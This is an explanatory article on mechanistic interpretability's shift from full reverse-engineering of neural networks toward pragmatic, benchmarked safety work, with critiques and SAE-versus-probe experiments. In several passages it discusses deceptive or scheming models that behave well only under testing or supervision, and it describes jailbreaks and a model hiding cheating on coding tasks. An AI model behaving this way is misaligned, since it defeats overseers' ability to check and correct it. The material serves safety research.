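# How interpretability research shifted from understanding AI models toward practical use

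## What interpretability research is and what it first set out to do

Interpretability research explains how an AI model produces its outputs. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, does this by studying the model's internal parts and computations. Until about 2024, the leading groups in that branch pursued what is called ambitious interpretability, a complete or near-complete account of how a neural network computes. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from that goal to "pragmatic" work, aimed directly at safety problems and checked on measurable tasks. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar turn at Anthropic towards research likely to affect safety work within 18 months.

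Researchers were explaining AI models, with other aims, long before mechanistic interpretability began. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one line of work on building models simple enough to read, such as decision trees, and another on explaining why a model made a particular decision. Much of explainable AI belongs to the second line. Its common methods, such as SHAP and LIME, score how much each part of an input contributed to an output, and its users are often people who must justify or check a decision. Researchers in natural language processing separately studied what language models had learned about grammar and meaning. Mechanistic researchers instead asked how a network solves a whole class of problems.

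### Features and superposition

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. When the network processes an input, it uses those weights to compute numbers called activations. The activations at each layer form a list x for each word or piece of a word. In the small research model Pythia-70M, this list is 512 numbers long. In many layers, each position in the list is called a neuron.

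Few neurons in a language model stand for only one thing, which makes the model harder to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and look instead for features, the separate properties that a network represents. There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", and admitted that this is slightly circular. They also assumed that each feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, so that the activations are a weighted sum of the patterns present. This assumption holds often enough to be useful, but not always.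 Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, cite models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

Directions matter because a network can hold more features than it has neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. For example, suppose one neuron that can take negative values must carry two features, A and B, each either absent (0) or present (1). The network sets the neuron to A − B. A later layer reads A as ReLU(A − B) and B as ReLU(B − A), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

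| Present | Neuron | Reading of A | Reading of B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme fails only when both features are present. If each appears in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both appear in 0.25% of inputs, and the average error is 0.005. Keeping the neuron for A and always reading B as zero would give an average error of 0.05, ten times as much. If each feature appears in 90% of inputs, sharing the neuron gives the larger error (1.62 against 0.9), so sharing is better only when features are rare.

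Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in tiny trained networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs, the arrangement in the table. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), this works when far fewer features are active at once than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how closely large models follow the toy ones.

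A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a model that together carry out one computation. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by activation patching. Bereska and Gavves give the example of running a model on a phrase about the Colosseum, saving its activations, and then running it on a matching phrase about the Eiffel Tower with one saved activation pasted in. If the prediction changes from Paris to Rome, the pasted activation helps represent the location.

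### Three basic tools

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, drawn from a long list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|f_i|

The first line computes how active each feature is, and the second rebuilds the activations from those features, using one column of W_dec as each feature's direction. Training minimizes the loss, whose first term penalizes poor rebuilding and whose second penalizes the use of many features, with λ setting the balance. The autoencoder could lower the penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking every f_i and lengthening the columns to match. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues prevented this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) by fixing the length of each direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes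 another remedy, which multiplies each term of the penalty by the length of its column. An SAE learns its features without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one means.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one chosen property from the activations:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. To detect harmful requests, a researcher collects examples of harmful and harmless ones and trains the probe to find the weights w that best separate them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

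Steering changes behaviour by adding a direction to the activations while the model runs:

x → x + αv

The steering vector v is often just the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts. α sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the property. Steering and probing are far simpler than SAEs, which is one reason later comparisons of these methods with SAEs mattered so much.

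All three are white-box methods, which use a model's internals. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs, outputs and chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

### The ambitious programme, 2015 to 2024

The programme grew out of work on image models. In 2015 engineers at Google drew wide attention to feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts an image step by step until a chosen part of the network responds as strongly as possible. The resulting picture suggests what that part detects. By 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had moved from studying single neurons to studying circuits, and described how an image model builds detectors for curves and other shapes from simpler ones. Researchers found similar curve detectors in several image models, which encouraged the hope that a catalogue of one network's parts would also apply to others.

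Olah and others continued this approach at Anthropic, where they applied it to the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. In 2021 they analysed a one-layer transformer that had no ordinary neurons, only attention heads, the parts that move information between words. In 2022 they described induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. The same year Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". These explanations were detailed but covered only narrow behaviours. The 2021 method did not work on transformers with ordinary neurons, even those with a single layer, because the neurons were polysemantic.

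Anthropic tried to get around this by training models in which superposition could not arise, even networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with another small calculation, in which a neuron either fires or stays silent and exactly one of four equally likely features is present at a time. Each feature is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise must split its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition.

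The remaining option was to take ordinary models apart after training, which researchers did with sparse autoencoders. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, traces them to work around 2011 that recovered edges and similar features from images. In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues applied them to two small language models, and a month later Bricken and colleagues published a much more detailed study of a one-layer transformer. Bricken's team trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation samples from the model's 512 neurons and focused on one run that yielded 4,096 features, many with a fairly clear meaning.

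This looked like the missing step, and in 2024 the large laboratories scaled it up. Google DeepMind's team later wrote that it had taken up SAEs because they might give an interpretable version of any activation, which would have made much of the field's other work easier. Neel Nanda, who leads that team, had once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models fully, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025. The field was tiny for such an aim, with perhaps 50 full-time positions in April 2024 by Anthropic's estimate, 17 of them on Anthropic's own team.

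### How researchers measured progress

Researchers judged an SAE mostly by how well it rebuilt the activations for a given number of active features. A better SAE had a lower error at the same sparsity. They also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measured how much of its ability to predict text survived. Anthropic's figures for a one-layer model, from SAEs with 131,072 features each, show the trade-off:

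| Sparsity penalty λ | Features active at once | Normalised squared error | Prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.03 | 98% |
| 5 | 39 | 0.07 | 96% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.13 | 91% |

These percentages make SAEs look better than they are. The zero point for "loss recovered" is usually a model with the relevant activations wiped out, which is a very low bar. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that the last small reductions in prediction loss take by far the most computing power in training. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer typically left a language model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting an SAE with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing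 power.

The other test was whether people could understand the features. Since nobody could inspect thousands of them by hand, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated score. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active, writes a description of the feature, and uses that description to predict how active it will be in other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. A feature described as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one described as legal terms and court references scored only 0.19. On average, SAE features scored well above neurons and the directions found by older statistical methods, but this advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

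The researchers knew that these measures were proxies. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single satisfactory metric and found none. Six months later, Anthropic still had no gold standard and said that its latest improvements had focused on lowering the training loss, without addressing the fact that this loss was not what the team ultimately cared about.

### Why alignment researchers wanted full understanding

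People who worry about advanced AI wanted interpretability for more than debugging because behavioural tests cover only a limited number of situations. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test can produce the same results as one that behaves well everywhere, and more tests of the same kind may not reveal the difference. Cunningham and colleagues open with the risk that future AI systems might deceive people in pursuit of undesirable goals, and present mechanistic interpretability as a way to reduce it. If deception depends on some internal feature, a monitor could detect that feature even when the model's words look innocent. Bricken and colleagues list such monitoring among the things a good decomposition would allow.

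Similarly, two models with different goals will act alike whenever the same action serves both goals. That may be nearly always the case in training, where developers reward the behaviour they want. Developers could not tell the models apart by their outputs until circumstances changed, perhaps after deployment. Understanding how each model chooses its actions might reveal the difference earlier.

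The largest hope was to guarantee that a model would not do certain things, such as deceive its users, by listing every feature in it and explaining its computations in terms of that list. Elhage and colleagues named this "enumerative safety", and Cunningham and colleagues described it as an ambitious dream of the field. Listing features was attractive because nobody could check a network's possible internal states one by one. The number of states grows exponentially with the network's size, whereas a list of independent parts might be long but finite.

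Guaranteeing that a model contains no mechanism for deception requires a complete or nearly complete dictionary of its features, because the mechanism could involve features the dictionary leaves out. A partial dictionary can be enough to find evidence of deception, since one clear example is sufficient. In 2024, the best dictionaries still left out a great deal.

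## The arguments that understanding alone was not enough

Critics questioned the value of interpretability research years before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a large language model. Their objections rest on different premises, though people often treat them as a single demand that the work be useful. Research with no practical use could answer some of these objections.

### No agreed meaning and no agreed test

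The oldest complaint is that the word "interpretable" was poorly defined. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that papers kept calling some models interpretable and others not, without defining the term. After reading the literature, Lipton concluded that researchers did not share even an unwritten definition, which gave their claims a "quasi-scientific character". Some meant transparency, where a person can follow how the model works. Others meant explanations produced after the fact, which may reveal nothing about the mechanism. Even transparency could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training method comes with mathematical guarantees.

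A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are not always easier to interpret than neural networks, though many people assumed they were. A person may be able to step through a small network in a reasonable time, but not a linear model with a huge number of inputs. The weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, vaccination may have a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton asked researchers to choose a specific definition of interpretability before calling a model interpretable. He also asked those who offered after-the-fact explanations to state an objective and show that the explanations achieved it.

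Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, worked out what such evidence might look like. They thought that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. Nobody can list every situation in which a partly self-driving car might fail, for example, or every way in which a credit model might discriminate. They described three kinds of test:

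- People do a real job with the help of the explanations, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Explanations written by other people serve as the baseline.
- Volunteers do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation of it.
- Researchers measure a stand-in such as sparsity, with no people involved. This works best once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

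The usual measures of sparse autoencoders, reconstruction error and sparsity, belong to the kind of evaluation that involves no human participants. The automated score for feature descriptions is closer to a test with volunteers, but a language model takes the volunteer's place. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted such substitutes for methods that are not yet mature, which is a fair defence of the 2023 work.

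Others doubted the goal of interpretability as well as the tests. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin complained that the field had drifted away from real problems, and urged people to use models that are interpretable to begin with. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so it is a poor guide to solving the problems that led people to ask for it.

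Mechanistic researchers have a good reply to much of this because they ask a narrower question. They try to match parts of a network to parts of an algorithm that a person can understand. Such a claim predicts what will happen when someone patches a component, and the prediction can fail. But the lack of an exact definition of a feature weakens this reply. The general dispute also continues. A January 2026 paper, also titled *Position* but unrelated to the one on sparse autoencoders, proposes to define interpretability relative to a particular human user, using four mathematical symmetries.

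### Little use to engineers

Since 2023 the safety researcher Stephen Casper has made the more practical complaint, in a series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, that interpretability tools have not proved very useful to the people who build AI systems. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) gave an example while discussing the series in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion needed a filter for forbidden content. They simply compared each image's internal representation with those of a list of taboo concepts, and blocked the image if the similarity was too high.

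In 2024 Casper sorted safety-oriented interpretability work into five tiers.

| Tier | What the researchers have done | Casper's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pontification | Looked at results and asserted an interpretation | Common in the field |
| 2. Basic science | Made a prediction from the interpretation and confirmed it | None named |
| 3. Toy demonstrations | Done something useful in a simplified or hand-picked setting | Removing a known gender bias from a small model; "Golden Gate Claude" |
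| 4. Useful engineering | Done a useful task better than other methods, or competitively with them | Teaching chess experts new concepts found inside AlphaZero |
| 5. Net safety benefit | Shown that the tool reduces risk more than it helps to build stronger AI | None |

Golden Gate Claude was a version of Anthropic's model in which researchers had turned up a single feature, so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Casper found it impressive but would have preferred a harder test, such as making the model forget something. He rated the chess study by Schut and colleagues (2023) higher because skilled players learned ideas from it that would have been hard to get another way. The fifth tier is a separate requirement, because a tool might be very useful to engineers and still make the world more dangerous if they mostly used it to build more capable models.

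In May 2024 Casper also listed things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do and gave each a probability. The paper's score was the number of things it did minus the number he expected, which came to −0.74. He then made eight new predictions, all of which required sparse autoencoders to compete with other methods in a fair comparison, and expected the next big laboratory paper to fulfil 1.65 of them. A forecasting market gave a 63% chance that such methods would beat baselines on some downstream task within a year, which Casper thought was too low. In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

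Christopher Potts of Stanford University gives the fullest reply in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He lists cases in which studying a network's internals led to a better network. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of tracing an image classifier's decisions to find a design that beat all others on a standard test. The discovery of induction heads helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer. Careful study of how transformers keep track of word order helped researchers lengthen the inputs that language models accept.

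These examples refute the claim that interpretability never leads to anything. But some of them count only if "interpretability" includes any close study of how networks behave, a broad definition that Potts accepts. Casper had already rejected one example that Potts gave him, a fine-tuning method inspired by experiments on model internals, because the experiments had supplied only a general idea and not a specific finding. Most of the improvements were also to models' capabilities, which does not help in reaching the fifth tier.

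Potts largely concedes the point on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature at any stage. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to cite. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a huge amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise.

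### Doubts about the route to safety

Segerie asked how interpretability would reduce the risks from AI even if it succeeded. He started from Neel Nanda's list of 20 possible ways and rejected most of them, usually because something simpler would do the same job. He thought that if Google DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, it would probably have found it with ordinary prompts. He also worried that interpretability was taking people away from other work they could be doing. At one training programme for safety researchers in June 2023, 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability.

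Segerie's best argument is about enumerative safety. Even with a complete list of a model's features, researchers would still have to decide which ones are dangerous, and he thinks that this question makes little sense for a single feature. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may just mean that the model can recognise a gun, and a model can represent the concept of lying without telling any lies. The worrying abilities, such as hacking or awareness of its own situation, are combinations of ordinary features like the date and the user's needs, and a model without those features would be much less useful.

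Segerie also quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who points out that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when someone examines it. It might behave well under supervision because that is generally a good way to gain influence, and not yet have a plan for when the supervision ends. Hubinger compares this to a factory robot, which doesn't need to plan for waking up in a jungle.

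Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, replied that this is the wrong way to judge new science, since nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Abram Demski wrote that much of the post shows only that existing work is unimpressive, and that "we can just do better work". But he agreed with the criticism of enumerative safety, at least in the form that Segerie attacked. Better dictionaries would not solve the problem of the gun feature, because researchers would still have to show how features combine to produce behaviour, which is much harder than listing them.

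In a later review of his own post, Segerie admitted that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected and that he had probably been wrong to think useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish. But he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more classical ones at a practical task on a realistic model.

### Too little of the model is explained

In December 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues published a dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, in which Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued the sceptical side. Their main complaint was that existing explanations account for too little of what models do. Researchers measure this much as they do for sparse autoencoders, except that they replace part of the model with something that does only what the explanation describes. An explanation scores zero if the model then performs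 only as well as it does with that part's output fixed at its average.

By this measure, even the best-known findings looked incomplete. Replacing an induction head with a program that does strict induction would recover perhaps 10 to 20% of the head's contribution. Nanda's favourite counterexample was a head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating words it has already seen. His students' explanation recovered 77% of that head's contribution, and a more specific version of the explanation recovered 30 to 40%.

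Greenblatt thought the right bar for large models was about 99%. Suppose, for illustration, that guessing from word frequencies alone gives a prediction loss of 7, an older model has a loss of 2.0, and a newer, more capable model has a loss of 1.9. The newer model improves on guessing by 5.1, and the older model achieves 5.0 of that, or 98%. An explanation of the newer model that recovers 95% leaves a loss of about 2.16, which is worse than the older model's, so it might not explain any of the abilities that make the newer model a concern. Greenblatt roughly estimated that recovering less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

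Nanda called this "a compelling point" but did not accept the proposed standard. He expected the safety-relevant differences between two such models to be mostly in a few crucial places where one gets something right and the other gets it wrong, so explaining those places might be enough. He also suspected that some of the lost performance came from the measurement, because replacing one part of a model gives the rest inputs it has never seen. He agreed, though, that enumerative safety would need something like 99.9%.

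Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind doubted in the comments that the field could reach 99%. He wrote that doing so with existing methods means including so much of the model that the explanation is no longer sparse. He guessed that models really are that messy. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, guessed instead that the methods were still primitive. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that could settle this.

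The sceptics also thought that even a complete explanation would leave some questions open. Their example was scheming, in which a model behaves well to hide other goals. Even if researchers turned a model into a huge program with readable variables, its parts might interact in ways nobody had foreseen. The sceptics thought that even if interpretability went well, it was unlikely to shift the odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold shift would lower a 20% estimate of the chance of scheming to about 2.4%. That reduction is not negligible, but it is far from the guarantee that the ambitious programme aimed for.

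The dialogue also contains a test that avoids the argument about 99%. Researchers could choose a task that separates strong models from weak ones, such as a set of programming problems on which GPT-4 scores 50% and GPT-3.5 scores 20%. Greenblatt said he would be impressed by an explanation that reached 40%, which would cover two-thirds of the gap, but he doubted that anyone could produce one.

The sceptics advised Nanda to steer his students towards either immediately useful projects or direct tests of the ambitious hopes, and away from applying mediocre methods to ever larger models. One project they discussed was explaining why Llama 2, a chat model, refuses some requests. A week later Andy Arditi posted first experiments on that question. In a 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal by making simple changes to the activations, and Casper includes this paper among examples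 of the third tier. Wiblin summarises Nanda's views by July 2025 as having moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". His team's later turn to proxy tasks, which Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, resembles what the sceptics had recommended. They were not the only influence, since Nanda was already looking for such projects at the time of the dialogue.

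### Complex systems and a poor record

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, went further and argued that mechanistic interpretability starts at the wrong level. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. Neural networks are similarly complex systems, with huge numbers of weak connections, so researchers should begin with patterns across the whole system. They also argued that a leading model's terabytes of weights probably can't be reduced to a paragraph that a person can hold in mind. A shorter account would have to leave out rare cases, which often carry the danger.

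The point about rare cases is strong, and it fits well with Greenblatt's. Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is less reasonable, because the ambitious programme never needed one that short. In August 2023, commenting on Segerie's post, Greenblatt had described success as an explanation perhaps a thousand times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is about 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, which people would search for answers to particular questions. Producing such an explanation may well be impossible too, but not because of the limits of human memory.

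Potts answers the general argument by comparing AI research with biology. Biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The comparison does not clearly favour either side, since biologists have learned a great deal from studying both molecules and whole animals.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also say they have data. They describe five lines of work and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", though some of the cases support this conclusion better than others.

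- **Feature visualisation.** Typical images are hard to make sense of, and many neurons are polysemantic, a problem that mechanistic researchers had already tried to solve with sparse autoencoders.
- **Saliency maps.** These highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most. Researchers found that some of the maps barely changed when they set layers of the network to random values. This is a serious failure, but of a method that scores inputs and does not try to explain circuits.
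- **A neuron in BERT, an early language model.** It seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset, and the pattern vanished. The lesson is to test explanations on new data.
- **Chinchilla.** Researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing one task in this model of 70 billion parameters, and found parts that worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. This is good evidence that circuit analysis was slow and incomplete on large models.
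- **Sparse autoencoders.** Google DeepMind's result on harmful intent is the most direct evidence on the list.

Sparse autoencoders have done better than saliency maps on the test with random values. In the comments on Greenblatt and colleagues' dialogue, Sam Marks described training autoencoders on the small model Pythia-70M and on a copy with random weights. On the random copy, the most interesting features responded to single words or pieces of words, and most of the others had no visible pattern. Two autoencoders trained on the real model from different starting points found very similar features, with a similarity score above 0.95. Marks recalled a score below 0.3 between the real model and the random copy. Anthropic ran a similar check and also found the random model's features much less interpretable, though the automated score was about the same for both models. This may be because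 features that respond to a single word are easy to describe.

The record shows that several methods had fallen short of expectations and that none had fully explained a large model, but not that the returns were close to zero. The list includes only disappointments, leaving out induction heads and the chess study. It also counts more than a decade of effort, though circuit research on language models was only about four years old. Even Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to keep looking inside models, but they favour representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to read or change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks helped to develop it, and much of it works like the probes and steering vectors that mechanistic researchers use.

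### Usefulness as proof that a finding is real

Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wanted practical results for a different reason. In an August 2024 talk, he worried that any interpretability finding might be an illusion, as with the saliency maps that looked just as convincing on a random network, or might be true but unimportant. For example, someone might discover that GPT-2 represents the phrase "tough luck" with numbers 1.00001 times larger than they should be, which has no effect on anything the model does.

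Checks with random networks can catch illusions, but researchers usually invent such checks after they have mistaken an illusion for a real finding. Marks proposed a more general test: use the finding to solve a problem that nobody else can solve. The goal must make sense without mentioning interpretability, so "make the model more honest" counts and "find the circuit for honesty" does not. The method must also beat the best alternative with the same information. An illusory finding should fail when someone tries to use it, and a trivial one should make no difference.

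This argument is about evidence, so the problem itself need not be important. Marks accepted toy problems as long as the comparison was fair. Shah had made a similar argument in a 2023 reply to Segerie, saying that practical tasks were worthwhile even when other methods would do better. He thought a task "keeps you honest" because researchers who do not understand what is going on will fail at it. He also noted the objection that people who aim at practical tasks may neglect basic problems such as superposition.

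Marks's own example shows how easily the test can mislead when the baseline is weak. He and his colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learned to detect gender. The team then removed the internal features that seemed related to gender, and the classifier recognised profession instead. The method beat the only reasonable baseline they could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training works about as well. He now worries that the method is just "fancy token deletion", and will keep worrying until someone finds a task on which the method succeeds and deleting words fails.

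Marks later added that researchers should choose problems by considering whether ordinary training could fix them. If developers can see a problem in a model's behaviour, they can usually collect examples of good and bad behaviour and train the model to do better, and interpretability is unlikely to beat that. He puts sycophancy, resistance to jailbreaks and most classifiers in this group. Interpretability has a better chance when developers can't see the problem or can't get the right data. For example, reviewers may miss subtle cheating on a programming task even though the model internally represents that it cheated. Or all the chest X-rays showing pneumonia may come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. A classifier can then score perfectly by recognising the hospital, and more training on the same images will not correct it.

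By this rule, sparse autoencoders were unpromising for detecting harmful intent from the start, because people can label harmful requests and train an ordinary classifier on them. The poor result is still good evidence against using them for this. It is weaker evidence about problems that leave no trace in behaviour, which were the main reason alignment researchers wanted interpretability.

### What would answer each objection

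Casper and Segerie want interpretability research to be useful, and a perfect account of GPT-2 small would not satisfy either of them unless someone did something valuable with it. Greenblatt's complaint is about coverage, and researchers could largely answer it, even without any practical application, if they could pick parts of a large model at random and explain 99% of what those parts do. Lipton wants only a clear claim and a test that fits it. Hendrycks and Hiscott would need to see a bottom-up explanation that works on a large model, including in rare cases. Marks asks for practical results as a way to check whether researchers have understood something, so another test that is equally hard to pass by luck might work as well.

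These demands can conflict. A linear probe that reliably caught a dangerous behaviour would be useful engineering by Casper's standard, but it would tell researchers very little about how the model works. Marks does not count a probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier. A team that judges its work only by usefulness may therefore do best with methods that explain less.

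## Experiments comparing interpretability tools with simpler methods

Early in 2025, several groups compared interpretability tools with simpler methods on practical tasks, as Casper and Marks had called for. Most of them tested sparse autoencoders, because the field had put so much work into these. The autoencoders did worse than the simpler methods in nearly every comparison. Later work got somewhat better results from them in steering, but researchers still disagree about whether the tasks were well chosen.

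### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether SAEs could compete with standard methods on any useful task. They chose to test this by detecting harmful requests to a chat model, Gemma 2 9B, and published the results in March 2025. Some of the requests included a jailbreak, which is wording meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A detector that recognises only known jailbreaks is not much use, so the team tested on jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

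The team compared two kinds of probe. A dense probe, the ordinary kind, reads all the activations at one layer, while a sparse probe reads only a few SAE features. They expected the dense probe to perform better on requests similar to its training data, but thought the sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar requests.

The reason was accidental patterns in the training data. In an early version of the dataset, only the harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. A dense probe can easily pick up such patterns because it can combine many numbers. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would have a feature, or a small cluster of features, for each. A probe limited to a few of these features should then have learned what makes a request harmful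 and ignored the accidental patterns.

The training set had 4,046 examples, some of which used one of four jailbreaks. The 3,850 test examples came from other sources and used two different jailbreaks. The team also included requests that only look harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

The dense probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the sparse probe did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

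The SAEs may have done worse because they had been trained on general text rather than real conversations. The team therefore trained new SAEs on chats, and separately gave the old ones extra training on chats. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, and the extra training closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

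The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs. The team had noticed the question marks by looking at SAE features, then cleaned the data for both probes. Without this cleaning, the dense probe might have learned the wrong pattern and done worse.

The researchers found it hard to say why the sparse probe did worse than the dense one. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working properly while the dense probe combines many concepts. Or the model may represent the concept, but the SAE failed to learn it. The researchers called the result disheartening, but wrote that it would not have changed their plans without similar results from other groups.

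### Adding SAEs to a set of ordinary methods

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported the broadest of those other results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for which they collected 113 classification datasets. The tasks included telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page and whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text. Nanda was also the senior author of this study, so it is not fully independent of the DeepMind work.

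The study measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The ordinary methods were logistic regression (a dense linear probe) and four other standard classifiers. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

The authors did not simply ask which method had the higher average. They imagined someone who already has the five ordinary methods, tries them all on a validation set, and uses the one that scores best there. They then gave this person SAE probes as well, and measured how the score on a separate test set changed. An invented example shows why the change can be negative:

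| | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary method | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Here the person switches to the SAE probe because it scores higher in validation, and the test score falls by 0.02. This procedure also prevents the common mistake of training probes on many SAEs and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, so they tested harder conditions where a few meaningful features might be an advantage. They cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes now had the best validation score on up to 40 datasets, but adding them still did not improve the average test score.

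In two further conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so a simpler comparison between SAE probes and logistic regression was needed. In the first, up to half of the training examples were deliberately mislabeled. In the second, the kind of text changed between training and testing, for example through translation. SAE probes did no better than logistic regression in the first condition and did worse in the second.

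One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English text, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French text. The feature responded mainly to the English words and was not active on the French phrase at all. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this.

The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look more successful than it is. Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. Its probes took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token (a word or piece of a word). When they copied Anthropic's approach, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. They then built an ordinary probe that learns how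 much weight to give each token, and the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent gain had come from reading the whole text, which doesn't require an SAE.

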